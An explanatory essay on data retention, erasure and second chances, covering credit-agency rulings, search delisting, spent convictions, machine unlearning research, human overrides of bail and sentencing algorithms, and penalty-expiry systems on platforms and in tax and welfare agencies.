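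### How long may a credit agency remember a debt?

Two people went through insolvency in Germany, and a court cancelled their remaining debts. The public insolvency register shows such a discharge for six months, but SCHUFA, the best-known German credit agency, copied the entries and kept them for three years, as the industry's code of conduct allowed.

Without a person's consent, a credit agency may store a record of their bankruptcy discharge only if it needs the record to pursue a legitimate interest, and the person's own interests don't outweigh that interest. In December 2023 the EU's top court ruled that the person's interests outweigh the agency's after six months (Court of Justice of the EU, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices*, 2023). A discharge is meant to let someone back into economic life, yet lenders treated it as a bad sign.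 German lawmakers had already decided that the public needed to know about a discharge for only six months, so an agency must delete its copy as soon as possible after that. Earlier in 2023, the credit agency SCHUFA had cut its own storage period to six months. The ruling doesn't depend on the record having lost its predictive value, and it probably hadn't, since American bankruptcies still indicate extra risk after seven years.

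Debtors then tried to extend the ruling to ordinary bills. One had paid three debts from 2019 to 2021 up to 21 months late, and SCHUFA still described the risk of default as "very critical". In April 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Cologne awarded the debtor €500. It reasoned that credit agencies have to remove an entry after payment because Germany's public debtors' register does. 2B Advice's *Schufa ruling* (2025) notes that Hesse's data protection authority had approved SCHUFA's practice.

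Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) overturned that judgment in December 2025. heise's *Credit data storage* explains that SCHUFA had learned of these debts directly from the creditors, so keeping them longer did not undermine any deletion date in a public register. This distinction makes sense as a reading of the European ruling, but it can look arbitrary to a debtor. SCHUFA has to delete an unpaid bill it found in the public register when the register does, but it may keep the same bill for three years if the creditor reported it.

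The BGH generally approved the retention periods in the industry's revised code of conduct, which took effect in January 2025. An agency may keep a settled debt on record for three years after payment. The period falls to 18 months if the person had only one unpaid claim, paid it within 100 days of the report to the agency, and has no entries from the public registers. The judges added that a debtor must be able to argue that special circumstances justify a shorter period. This is close to the approach Lord Reid accepted in *British Oxygen*, which allowed a firm policy as long as the decision-maker was willing to listen.

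That exception may help few debtors. In a January order, LG Landshut (2026), three appeal judges considered the case of a man who in 2022 paid a debt that a creditor had reported in 2008. Banks refused him loans because of the entry, and he said he had forgotten the debt while living abroad. The judges said that refused loans are a normal consequence of an entry and that forgetting a debt is not a special circumstance. On this view, the ordinary harm from a record can't justify deleting it early, so a debtor would need some rarer misfortune.

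German courts defend keeping settled defaults on file for three years mainly because these records help predict new defaults. In OLG München (2025), the higher regional court in Munich held that a settled default still significantly raises the risk of a new one three years after payment. An industry paper in the Lobbyregister des Bundestags, the German parliament's lobbying register, uses SCHUFA's own calculations to argue that settled defaults make scores more accurate. SCHUFA also warns that without the data, consumers would get fewer loans and higher interest rates, the pooling effect that followed deletion in Chile.

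The date a retention period starts matters as much as its length. In Germany it starts when the debt is paid, so Dobbs, who cleared her debt in 2023, would have had it removed from her file at some point in 2026. In the United States it starts with the missed payment, and she has to wait until 2029. The American rule would have been much better for the man who paid after 14 years, because his debt would have dropped off his report around 2015, paid or not. The German rule gives people a reason to pay, but those who can't afford to may have the record for much longer.

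### Hiding a record from searches

In 1998 the Spanish newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed two notices of an auction of Mario Costeja González's property to recover social security debts. More than a decade later, a Google search for his name still led to the notices, although he had resolved the matter long before. Spain's data protection authority let the newspaper keep the notices because it had published them lawfully, but told Google to stop linking to them.

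In *Google Spain* (2014), the Court of Justice held that a search engine may have to remove a link from the results for a person's name even when the page is accurate and legal. The person's rights usually outweigh the company's commercial interest and the public's interest in finding the page, unless the person plays a role in public life. The page stays online, and searches for other words can still find it. In 2019 the Court added that Google need not remove such links worldwide. In another case that day, it held that if someone asks a search engine to remove outdated reports of a criminal case, the engine must at least rearrange its results so that the current legal position, such as an acquittal, comes first.

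Judges can show some mercy in these cases. In *NT1 and NT2 v Google* (2018), two businessmen asked the High Court in London to make Google remove links to information about their old convictions. NT2 won, having pleaded guilty to a conspiracy to intercept communications and shown remorse. NT1, who had been sentenced to four years for a conspiracy involving false accounting, lost, partly because he was still in business and still misled people about his past. Both convictions were spent, so a rule based only on dates would have treated the two men alike.

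Press reports are harder to challenge than search results. In *Zulässigkeit einer identifizierenden Berichterstattung unter Nennung einer früheren strafrechtlichen Verurteilung* (December 2025), Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) considered an article that named someone with an older conviction. The court weighed the person's rights against press freedom and did not treat the age of the conviction as decisive.

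### Banning the use of a record

The main US law on the age of records is the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. It bars reporting companies from including most negative information in their reports after seven years and bankruptcies after ten, but it doesn't require them to delete anything. Its big advantage over Article 5 of the GDPR, whose limit is "no longer than necessary", is that it sets specific time limits. In Europe, it took years of litigation to establish that the GDPR's limit meant six months for one kind of entry and perhaps three years for another.

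Even when the law sets a fixed number of years, people can disagree about when the period starts. A 2010 tenant-screening report on Gabriel Moran listed a drug charge from 2000 that a court had dismissed in 2004. If the seven-year limit ran from the dismissal, the firm could still report the charge. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that the limit ran from the charge, so the firm had reported it three years too late.

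The federal seven-year limit on reporting old records covered convictions until 1998, when Congress exempted them. Under federal law a screening firm can now tell an employer about a 60-year-old's shoplifting conviction at 19, though it usually can't report a murder charge that a jury rejected once seven years have passed. It is reasonable to treat a conviction as stronger evidence than a charge, but RAND's figures suggest that a misdemeanor conviction stops adding risk after about five years, so its predictive value can't justify reporting it for life. Some states, including California and Maryland, restrict the reporting of old convictions.

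The EU has also banned the use of some medical history. Lenders often require life insurance with a loan, and insurers used to charge cancer survivors much more or turn them down. Under a 2023 directive on consumer credit, which member states had to apply from November 20, 2026, insurers may not use a cancer diagnosis for such a policy once a set period has passed after treatment ends. Each country chooses the period, up to 15 years. France had already cut its period to five years. The directive covers consumer loans of up to €100,000 but not mortgages, though some national laws include them.

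Cancer survivors have done nothing that needs forgiving, so this rule isn't a form of mercy. It is useful here because it openly accepts that lenders may have to ignore a fact that still predicts risk. If survivors' risk remains slightly higher after the deadline, other borrowers will pay a little more, and lawmakers decided this was fair.

### Spent convictions

Under Britain's Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974, a conviction can become spent after a crime-free period, and the law then generally treats the person as though the offence had never happened. An employer who asks about convictions isn't entitled to hear about a spent one, and for most jobs can't lawfully dismiss or exclude someone because of it. Anyone who publishes a spent conviction out of malice can't rely on its truth as a defence to a defamation claim.

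Parliament shortened the rehabilitation periods for England and Wales in 2022, and the change took effect on October 28, 2023. For adults, the period starts when the whole sentence ends, including any time on licence in the community.

| Prison sentence | Old waiting period | Present waiting period |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | 2 years | 1 year |
| Over 6 months, up to 1 year | 4 years | 1 year |
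| Over 1 year, up to 2½ years | 4 years | 4 years |
| Over 2½ years, up to 4 years | 7 years | 4 years |
| Over 4 years | Never spent | 7 years, except for serious violent, sexual and terrorist offences |

Under the old law, a woman whose five-year sentence for fraud ended in 2015 would have had to admit her conviction for the rest of her life. It became spent as soon as the new periods took effect, because seven years had passed since her sentence ended. The periods depend on the length of the sentence, which reflects how serious the crime was more than how likely she is to reoffend. If she had committed another serious enough offence during those seven years, the old conviction would usually have remained unspent until the new one was spent too.

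Many jobs are exempt, including teaching, medicine and law, and checks for them can reveal spent convictions. Officials used to filter out some old and minor convictions only if a person had no others, and nobody had the authority to make an exception. In 1999 a court convicted a woman known as P of stealing a book worth 99 pence and of failing to appear in court while on bail. She was homeless at the time and had undiagnosed schizophrenia. When she later wanted to become a teaching assistant, the checks revealed both convictions. If she had turned up for her court date, the theft would have been her only conviction, and officials would have filtered it out. In 2019 the UK Supreme Court held that the rule about multiple convictions was disproportionate, and the government abolished it the following year.

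### What erasure leaves behind

The simplest problem with erasing a record is that copies may remain elsewhere. In OLG Nürnberg (2025), a woman had paid two phone company debts, one of €201.30 and one of just under €100, and asked a credit agency to delete the entries. The agency refused, and it had already passed them on to its customers. Even if she had won, those companies would still have had the information. The GDPR requires an organisation that erases data to tell every recipient, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, but a recipient may have its own grounds for keeping the data.

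A score derived from a record can also stay on file after the record is removed. Suppose a landlord stores Dobbs's score of 648 in his own file, and her default later drops off her credit report. The bureau will calculate a new score, but the landlord's file will still show 648. He may not know that a default caused it.

Trained models are more complicated, because it matters what kind of model it is. Suppose a lender's model puts Dobbs in a group of 10,000 past borrowers, of whom 1,500 defaulted. It gives the group a risk of 15%. If the lender removes her from the training data and recalculates, the risk is

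1,499 ÷ 9,999 = 14.99%.

Her chances of a loan are the same as before. Removing the default from the information the model receives when she applies would help her, because that changes the group the model puts her in.

Language models learn from huge amounts of text and sometimes memorise passages, including facts about individuals. An employer who asked a chatbot about an applicant could therefore learn of a conviction that a newspaper had since removed from its website. The information may also be false. In 2025 the privacy group noyb complained on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who ChatGPT said had murdered two of his children. He had never been accused of any crime. A company can block such an answer with a filter, but the information may remain in the model, just as a page stays online when Google removes a link to it.

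### Can a model forget?

The cleanest method is to delete the record and train the model again without it. **Machine unlearning** aims for the same result at a lower cost. In the strict version, the model after unlearning has to be statistically indistinguishable from one that never saw the record. A looser version allows a small difference. If *U* is the unlearned model and *R* is the retrained one, then for any set of possible models *S*,

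*e*^(−ε) ≤ P(*U* in *S*) ÷ P(*R* in *S*) ≤ *e*^ε,

where a smaller ε means a closer match. With ε = 0.1, no outcome is more than about 11% likelier under one procedure than under the other.

Bourtoule and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, showed how to meet the strict version without retraining everything. They divide the training data into separate parts, train a small model on each, and combine the small models' answers. With 20 parts, one deletion means retraining only one small model, or 5% of the work. The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. If 20 requests fall at random across the 20 parts, the expected number of models to retrain is

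20 × (1 − 0.95^20) ≈ 12.8.

Each small model is also trained on less data, which can make it less accurate. That may be acceptable for a credit score, but it is a serious drawback for a large language model, whose ability depends on learning from all its data together.

Developers have therefore tried to change a finished language model, for example by training it to give worse answers about whatever it should forget. In *TOFU*, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. They then used several unlearning methods to remove some of the authors and compared the results with a model never trained on those authors. None of the methods was effective.

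A model may also stop mentioning a fact while still containing it. Deeb and Roger (2024) took models that had been trained to forget certain facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and tested them on the rest. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy. Zhang and colleagues (2024) stored such models' numbers less precisely, which companies routinely do to make models cheaper to run. Models that had appeared to keep 21% of the unwanted knowledge then showed 83% of it. An employer using the cheaper version could get an answer that the developer thought it had removed.

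Lee and colleagues (2025) had better results in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a model to suppress the unwanted knowledge, then trained a partly or wholly fresh model to imitate it. The new model copied the behaviour without inheriting the suppressed knowledge, which was then much harder to restore. Their models were small, and the method still needs a large share of the computation of a full training run, so a company is unlikely to use it for every erasure request. Saving up requests and handling them in the next planned retraining seems more realistic, but someone would have to decide how many months' delay is acceptable.

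### What regulators require of trained models

Regulators disagree about whether a model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model doesn't store personal data, because it breaks text into fragments and keeps only the statistical relations between them. On that view, people can ask for corrections to what a chatbot produces but can't ask for anything to be erased from the model. The EDPB was more cautious in December 2024, saying that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of getting those data out of it, through an attack or ordinary questions, is insignificant. The tests by Deeb and Roger and by Zhang and colleagues are relevant here because they show that a model's failure to produce information is weak evidence that the information is gone.

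The EDPB also said that if a company trained a model unlawfully, a national authority may order it to delete the data or even the whole model. The US Federal Trade Commission similarly made the photo app company Everalbum delete the face-recognition software it had developed with users' pictures in 2021. Deleting a whole model is a remedy for serious misconduct by the company, so it would be an odd response to one man's conviction becoming spent.

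The EU may soon amend the GDPR and other digital laws through the Digital Omnibus, a package the European Commission proposed in November 2025. One part would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that information might not count as personal for a company that couldn't identify the person, even if someone else could. A firm that held Dobbs's default under a code number might then have had no duty to erase it at her request. The EDPB and the EDPS, which supervises the EU's own institutions, strongly urged lawmakers to reject the change (EDPB and EDPS, 2026).

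National governments agreed their position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They kept the existing definition (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*) but want the GDPR to state that companies may develop and run AI on personal data without consent, on the basis of a legitimate interest. Many companies already rely on that argument, and the new article would settle a legal dispute in their favour (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026), and noyb's *AI* (2026) calls it "digital expropriation".

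People would keep the right to object to such training. A successful objection is a ground for erasure under Article 17, so companies would more often face the question of what they must do about a model they have already trained. According to PPC Land's *Europe's privacy watchdogs reject Commission's plan to narrow GDPR protections*, the EDPB and EDPS would accept an exemption for sensitive data left in a model by accident only if deletion is impossible or takes disproportionate effort and the company has properly documented its attempt. If that became law, companies could claim that deletion was impossible in fewer cases as unlearning methods improved. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the governments can start only after that.

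## Do human overrides make automated decisions fairer or more arbitrary?

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR bans organisations from making decisions with legal or similarly serious effects by automated means alone, unless they need to do so for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent, such as a lender using software to refuse a loan, must let the person ask for a human to review the decision, put their side of the case and contest the result.

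A case against the German credit agency SCHUFA exposed a gap left by the word "alone." A bank had refused someone a loan because of a low SCHUFA score. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined its method but kept the weights secret, so the bank couldn't explain the score either. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and the bank made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. So a credit agency can't avoid Article 22 just because a bank employee signs off on whatever the score implies. The Court didn't say how often the employee would have to disagree with the score before it stopped being decisive.

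Britain has relaxed its version of the article. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations can automate most significant decisions without meeting one of the three exceptions, though strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and ask for human intervention. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", so a token signature shouldn't count as involvement.

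Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, including many used for credit, hiring, public benefits and law enforcement, so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse their output. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force in July (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

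All these laws are based on the assumption that a person with the power to change a result will use that power well. Researchers have tested this assumption mainly by studying American judges.

### Will the person disagree with the computer?

Automation bias can be strong even among experts. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For beginners, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

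Judges are much more willing to disagree with automated recommendations. In Kentucky, the median judge overruled recommendations of leniency about two-thirds of the time, according to Stevenson and Doleac (2018).

Before June 2011, Kentucky judges could see whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high, but they got no advice on what to do about it. The legislature then recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, and left the method of calculating risk unchanged. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) found that lenient decisions for these defendants rose by about 50%. Part of the rise may have come from judges who had previously ignored the risk levels, because the new law also required them to look. Allowing for that, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone increased leniency by 30% to 40% for defendants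 just below the high-risk line.

Leniency also rose by about 15 percentage points for people who faced minor charges and had no risk factors. The judges already knew that these people were low risk, so they learned nothing new from the advice. Albright's explanation is that a judge who releases someone against advice gets the blame if that person commits a crime, but the legislature shares the blame if it recommended the release.

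Fear of blame can also make judges follow harsh advice. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterwards. The extra detentions made little difference to how many defendants got into trouble. Officials who follow the computer to protect themselves may not believe its advice, so training them to recognise automation bias won't help.

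### Accurate overrides and consistent ones

When someone overrides the system, there are two separate things to check: whether the override predicted the outcome more accurately than the system did, and whether similar people got similar leniency.

Suppose a lender's software refuses 400 people who, like Dobbs, score 648, and 15% of them would default. Half have just signed permanent work contracts, which the score ignores. Of these, 5% would default, compared with 25% of the other half. The table shows four ways a loan officer might use his power to approve some of the 400.

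| People the officer approves | Default rate | Do similar people get the same answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone with a new contract | 5% | Yes |
| Those with a new contract whom he knows personally | 5% | No |
| Everyone widowed in the past year | 15% | Yes |
| Whoever applies on a Friday | 15% | No |

A bank that checked only repayments would rate the second practice as highly as the first, though the second is plain favouritism. It would also rate the third no higher than the fourth, although the third at least gives widowed applicants the same treatment for the same reason.

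### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

Accuracy is harder to measure for bail than for this invented lender, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. A strict judge can also have fewer failures than a lenient one, even if she is worse at judging which defendants are risky.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, dealt with both problems in a study of bail in a large mid-Atlantic city. To allow for strictness, they compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 83 of every 100 defendants, they asked how many of the 83 with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or been arrested again. The measure is

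judge's failure rate − algorithm's failure rate at the same release rate,

and a positive number means that the judge's departures from the algorithm made the decisions less accurate.

The court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, which let the researchers estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given score, so the failure rate among those defendants is close to the true rate for the whole group. Because the other judges' cases are similar, the same rate should apply to them. Where no judge released everyone, the researchers projected the trend across judges to a release rate of 100%.

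Angelova and colleagues' 2023 working paper covers 62 judges and 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. Their discretion raised the failure rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with the algorithm. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

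The more accurate and less accurate judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for similar-looking defendants. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the more accurate judges put much more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the less accurate judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also reacted more to recent events. After one defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they jailed more low-risk people in other cases, without any detectable gain in accuracy.

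These results are evidence against the idea that any human review is better than none, but they come from a rushed process. Judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything. An officer who reads a letter from Dobbs's employer has better information than they did. The court also couldn't reserve overrides for the best 10% of judges, because the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify them reliably.

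### Does the case matter more than the judge?

Kentucky's recommendations were the same for Black and white defendants with the same score, but Albright's 2024 version of the study found that the advice raised the rate of lenient bail by 9.4 percentage points among Black defendants and 17.5 points among white defendants. Before the change, the two groups had received lenient bail at about the same rate. Black defendants had higher scores on average, so the gap would have been 3.3 points even if judges had followed every recommendation. The actual gap was 9.3 points.

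Most of the difference arose because judges responded differently from one another, not because individual judges treated Black and white defendants differently. About three-quarters of the effect disappeared once the analysis allowed each judge a separate response to the reform. Judges who saw more Black defendants followed the lenient advice less often. Albright suggests that they may have expected less political cover in more racially mixed places, though the link was no longer statistically significant after controlling for whether a county was rural. The 2025 version leaves the unequal effect on Black and white defendants out of its abstract and conclusion, so this finding is less settled than the main one. Even if it holds, a Black defendant who pays bail because his county's judges ignore the advice has been treated differently from a white defendant with the same score elsewhere,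 whatever any one judge intended.

The choice of decision-maker can matter a great deal on Louisiana's parole panels, and the same seems to be true of bail in Texas. Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk* reports that a federal appeals court agreed that individual judges' bail decisions in Harris County, which includes Houston, were arbitrary in practice. The county has since reformed its system. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 22,361 later decisions there, in which magistrates chose between releasing someone on a promise to return and requiring secured bail.

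For each of 21 magistrates, researchers looked for a short set of yes-or-no questions, about facts such as age, earlier warrants and pending charges, that would reproduce the magistrate's decisions. For 17 magistrates, the questions matched at least 85% of the decisions, but the researchers had first removed the 18% of cases that no good model could predict. For a magistrate with an average share of such cases, matching 85% of the rest means matching about 70% of the full caseload. Always requiring secured bail would have matched 82.5% of the original decisions, although the questions also did well on a measure that counts both outcomes equally.

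The researchers read the paperwork in 100 of the removed cases and found an explanation every time. Sometimes a clerk or magistrate had ticked the wrong box, or the magistrate knew about a case in another county. In other cases the reason was a detail that the database doesn't record. For example, two men faced the same class of family assault charge. One had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle and was released on a promise. The other had punched his wife repeatedly and hit their three-month-old baby, and was not released this way. Manchanda and colleagues treat such cases as noise in the data, but this looks like the kind of judgment that defenders of discretion have in mind.

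Much of the remaining variation is harder to defend. Two similar cases had the same outcome about 76% of the time when they came before the same magistrate. With different magistrates, the rate fell to about 55%, little better than a coin toss. The rules that described two of the magistrates' decisions gave opposite answers in 94% of cases where the defendant was 24 or younger. Each magistrate was fairly predictable, but a defendant's chances depended heavily on who was on duty. Some of the mismatched cases may have differed in ways the database missed, as the two assault cases did.

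### When the override is meant as mercy

A defender of overrides could reply that accuracy is the wrong test. A judge who spares someone out of mercy may know that he is high risk, so his later arrest doesn't show that she misjudged him.

The best support for this reply comes from Virginia, which began giving judges risk scores for nonviolent and sex offenders in the early 2000s. The state recommended keeping nonviolent offenders out of prison or jail if they scored below a cutoff. In the 2019 version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac compared people just above and just below the cutoff, who were almost identical apart from the recommendation. They found that those just below it were six percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations to keep people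 out, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

Judges who used risk scores went easy on young defendants. Youth is among the best predictors of crime, so it raises the score, but courts have long treated it as a reason for a lighter sentence because young people seem less to blame. Using the scores raised young defendants' chance of being locked up by four percentage points relative to older defendants. The increase would have been 15 points if judges had always followed the recommendations. (Strictly, a judge who thinks a 19-year-old is less to blame is recognising a partial excuse, not showing mercy, but judging decisions only by their predictive accuracy overlooks both reasons for leniency.) The published version of the study, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), concludes that always following the recommendations would have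 reduced imprisonment overall but lengthened young people's sentences. Judges' discretion therefore protected young defendants but kept some other people in prison whom the algorithm would have let out.

The reply is much weaker for bail. Judges in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied could legally consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. In 1,000 typical cases there, the algorithm would recommend release in about 840, and judges would override about 100 of those. They would also override about 86 of the 160 recommendations to detain. More than half of the overrides were therefore harsher than the algorithm's recommendation, and mercy can't explain those.

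Researchers can partly separate mercy from error in lenient overrides by comparing people who share the fact that might have prompted the mercy. In a hypothetical group of 400 offenders, half are young. Among the young, 100 have a 20% risk of reoffending and 100 have a 40% risk. Among the older offenders, 100 have a 10% risk and 100 have a 30% risk. Two judges each spare 200 people from prison. The first is deliberately lenient to the young and spares 150 young and 50 older offenders, choosing those with the lowest risk in each age group. The second chooses carelessly and spares 50 people at each risk level.

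| Judge | Reoffenders among the 200 spared | If the algorithm spared any 200 | If it spared the same number in each age group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient to the young | 45 | 30 | 45 |
| Careless | 50 | 30 | 30 |

On the ordinary measure, both judges do much worse than the algorithm. When the comparison is between people of the same age, the first judge's gap disappears, because she ranked people correctly and chose to treat the young more gently, but the second judge's gap remains. Angelova and colleagues did a similar check on their bail judges and found much the same results within groups defined by age, race, education and seriousness of the charge, so hidden sympathy for the young is unlikely to explain those judges' poor results.

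This test works only for recorded reasons. If a judge was moved by an unrecorded letter from a prisoner's daughter, her decision will look careless in the data. Asking the judge to estimate the risk herself before she decides is more direct. A judge who gives a realistic estimate for a dangerous person and spares him anyway is being merciful, whereas one who gives a low estimate is mistaken. Reasons that judges have to log at the time will also be more credible than an appeal to mercy made after something has gone wrong.

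Even sincere mercy can be unfair if judges apply it unequally. In Virginia, judges were more likely to be lenient to white defendants with high risk scores than to Black defendants with the same scores. The scores didn't measurably widen racial gaps in sentencing statewide, but the gaps did widen in the courts that relied on the scores most. This illustrates the equality objection to mercy, since a Black 19-year-old could fairly ask why his youth counted for less than that of a white defendant with the same score. Researchers could test for this by checking whether judges give the same reduction for a fact such as youth, regardless of the defendant's race or which judge hears the case.

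### What oversight rules can excuse

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveys 41 such policies and argues that they can do harm even when they are well meant. He argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, because they defer to the system when it is wrong and override it when it is right. The requirement still makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt. If the system then harms someone, the agency and the company that built it can blame the official who failed to step in.

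Green's first step goes somewhat further than the evidence on judges supports, since a minority did improve on the algorithm, and the Harris County paperwork shows how often a record can be incomplete or wrong. Manchanda and colleagues say that people are always needed for such cases. But Green's second step can hold even when some overseers succeed. Australia's tribunal members correctly set aside individual Robodebt debts, but the government went on averaging other people's incomes. A law that let Louisiana's parole board override TIGER would have given Calvin Alexander a hearing, but it might also have made it easier to keep using a score that ignores his conduct in prison.

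Green proposes that an agency first have to justify using the algorithm at all, and then produce evidence that its planned oversight works. The public and its representatives could review that evidence before the system goes into use. He doesn't conclude that agencies should let the software decide alone. His proposal asks more of an agency than Article 14 does, because a system can give its overseers the means to reverse results without anyone having tested whether they reverse the right ones.

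An agency could run such a test much as Dratsch and colleagues did, by attaching wrong recommendations to some old cases with known outcomes and counting how many its staff caught. It could also give the same file to several officers, with a man's name on some copies and a woman's on others, to see whether their leniency depended on anything it shouldn't.

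## How can second chances be built in without becoming arbitrary?

Even an agency whose officers are good at overriding automated decisions has to decide which cases they review and what happens to everyone else. Social media companies, tax offices and welfare agencies impose so many penalties that they have had to make leniency routine. Their systems show how several designs work in practice and where each one fails.

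### Expiry dates

The simplest design gives each adverse record an expiry date. YouTube usually gives a warning for a first violation of its rules and strikes for later ones. A first strike stops a creator from uploading for a week, a second within 90 days stops her for two weeks, and a third in the same 90 days may end her channel. Each strike expires 90 days after YouTube issues it. Strikes on Facebook and Instagram last a year, according to Meta's *Counting strikes*, and for most violations the company gives no strike if the post is more than 90 days old.

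A system that counts only recent violations lets people pace them. A YouTube creator who earns two strikes, waits 91 days and repeats the pattern can collect about eight a year without ever having three at once, though YouTube can still remove a channel for repeated violations. The Oversight Board, the independent panel that reviews Meta's moderation, describes a similar case in *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026). Meta had restricted ten times, seven of them for 30 days, an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers, but the account was still below the number of strikes that leads to automatic removal. Staff banned it only after they saw two posts with a bullseye over a journalist's face.

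Britain's tax authority, HMRC, lets penalty points expire automatically for people who miss few deadlines, but requires a period of compliance from those who miss several. Under the system in *Penalties for Making Tax Digital for Income Tax*, each missed deadline adds a point that lapses after 24 months. At four points, the person pays £200, plus £200 for each further missed deadline, and the points stop lapsing. To clear them, she must meet every deadline for 12 months and file anything outstanding from the previous 24. Someone who misses a deadline every nine months never has more than three points, so she never pays. Someone who misses one every six months reaches four points after a year and a half, and then pays £200 each time because she never goes 12 months without missing a deadline.

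Scores need expiration dates as much as records do. If the bureau sold each score with a 60-day limit, the landlord who still has Dobbs's old score of 648 on file would have to request a new one. But the bureau can't see the landlord's files, so the limit would work only if a regulator or a court enforced it.

Platforms say little about whether people behave better after a second chance. Xbox (2023) reported that it had suspended fewer than 1% of players in 2022 and that only a third of those received a second suspension, which it took as a sign that players learn quickly. Some of the others may have left the platform. By the same figures, a suspended player was more than 30 times as likely to be suspended again as the average player was to be suspended at all, so a platform that lets strikes lapse probably loses some useful information.

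Meta lets people clear a first strike early by completing a short course on the rule they broke. Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education* (2025) reports that more than 2.1 million Facebook users and 290,000 Instagram users did so in three months, but it gives no figures on whether they broke the rules again. Nearly half of the Facebook users who answered a survey said they hadn't known the rule, and over 35% said Meta had misunderstood their post. If the second group was right, their strikes should have been reversed, and Meta does offer an appeal alongside the course. But a course that takes a few minutes can tempt people who did nothing wrong to skip the appeal, and a company that clears wrongful strikes this way may never count its mistakes.

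### Pausing a penalty

A hardship trigger stops an automatic penalty when there is some sign of trouble. HMRC's version is a phone call. Suppose a plumber owes £2,000 for the 2027–28 tax year and pays 120 days late. He owes 4% on day 15, another 4% on day 30, and 10% a year after that, which comes to

80 + 80 + 49 = £209.

If a taxpayer calls HMRC by day 15, agrees a payment plan and keeps to it, he pays no penalty. HMRC still collects the tax with interest, so he gains little by inventing a hardship. But he won't call if he is too ill or frightened to open the letter. If he calls on day 40, he has already run up the first £160 in penalties.

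Australia's welfare system has automatic triggers for second chances. Job seekers get a demerit when they miss an appointment or another required task without a valid reason. After the third demerit, the company that manages their job search must check whether they can meet its requirements, and after the fifth, the government agency Services Australia checks again. Anyone who can't meet the requirements has their demerits reset to zero, as does anyone who meets them all for six months. People found capable at the second check enter a penalty phase, in which they lose a week's payment, then two weeks', and then the whole payment.

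This design is sensible because the checks come before anyone loses money, but it failed at the last step. Until 2022, the law required officials to reduce or cancel the payment of someone who persistently failed to comply without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then gave them discretion to spare the person, but nobody changed the computer system, which went on cancelling payments automatically. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that 964 people had lost their payments unlawfully. Another 45 lost theirs after the head of the employment department had ordered a pause. Unlike the Dutch parents, who had no hardship clause, these job seekers had the legal equivalent of one for more than two years, but the software did not apply it.

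The payment reductions and cancellations were still on hold in December 2025. *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), from the employment department (DEWR), says that a person will weigh facts such as the risk of homelessness and any family violence before cutting a payment. An agency can test such a commitment cheaply by inventing a job seeker whom the law allows it to spare, running the case through the live system, and seeing whether the payment stops anyway.

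### Sending unusual cases to a person

In the Instagram case, the journalist got a review because she knew people who worked at Meta. They passed on her complaint twice. Meta removed one abusive post the first time, then found the threats and banned the account the second time. A target without such contacts might have waited much longer. The Oversight Board received more than 750 public comments, largely from users who didn't understand why Meta had disabled their accounts, and many of them said they had been unable to appeal. Access to a person was therefore quite arbitrary, both for people reporting abuse and for people whose accounts were disabled. The Board wants users to be able to explain themselves in writing and wants human reviewers to see borderline cases first.

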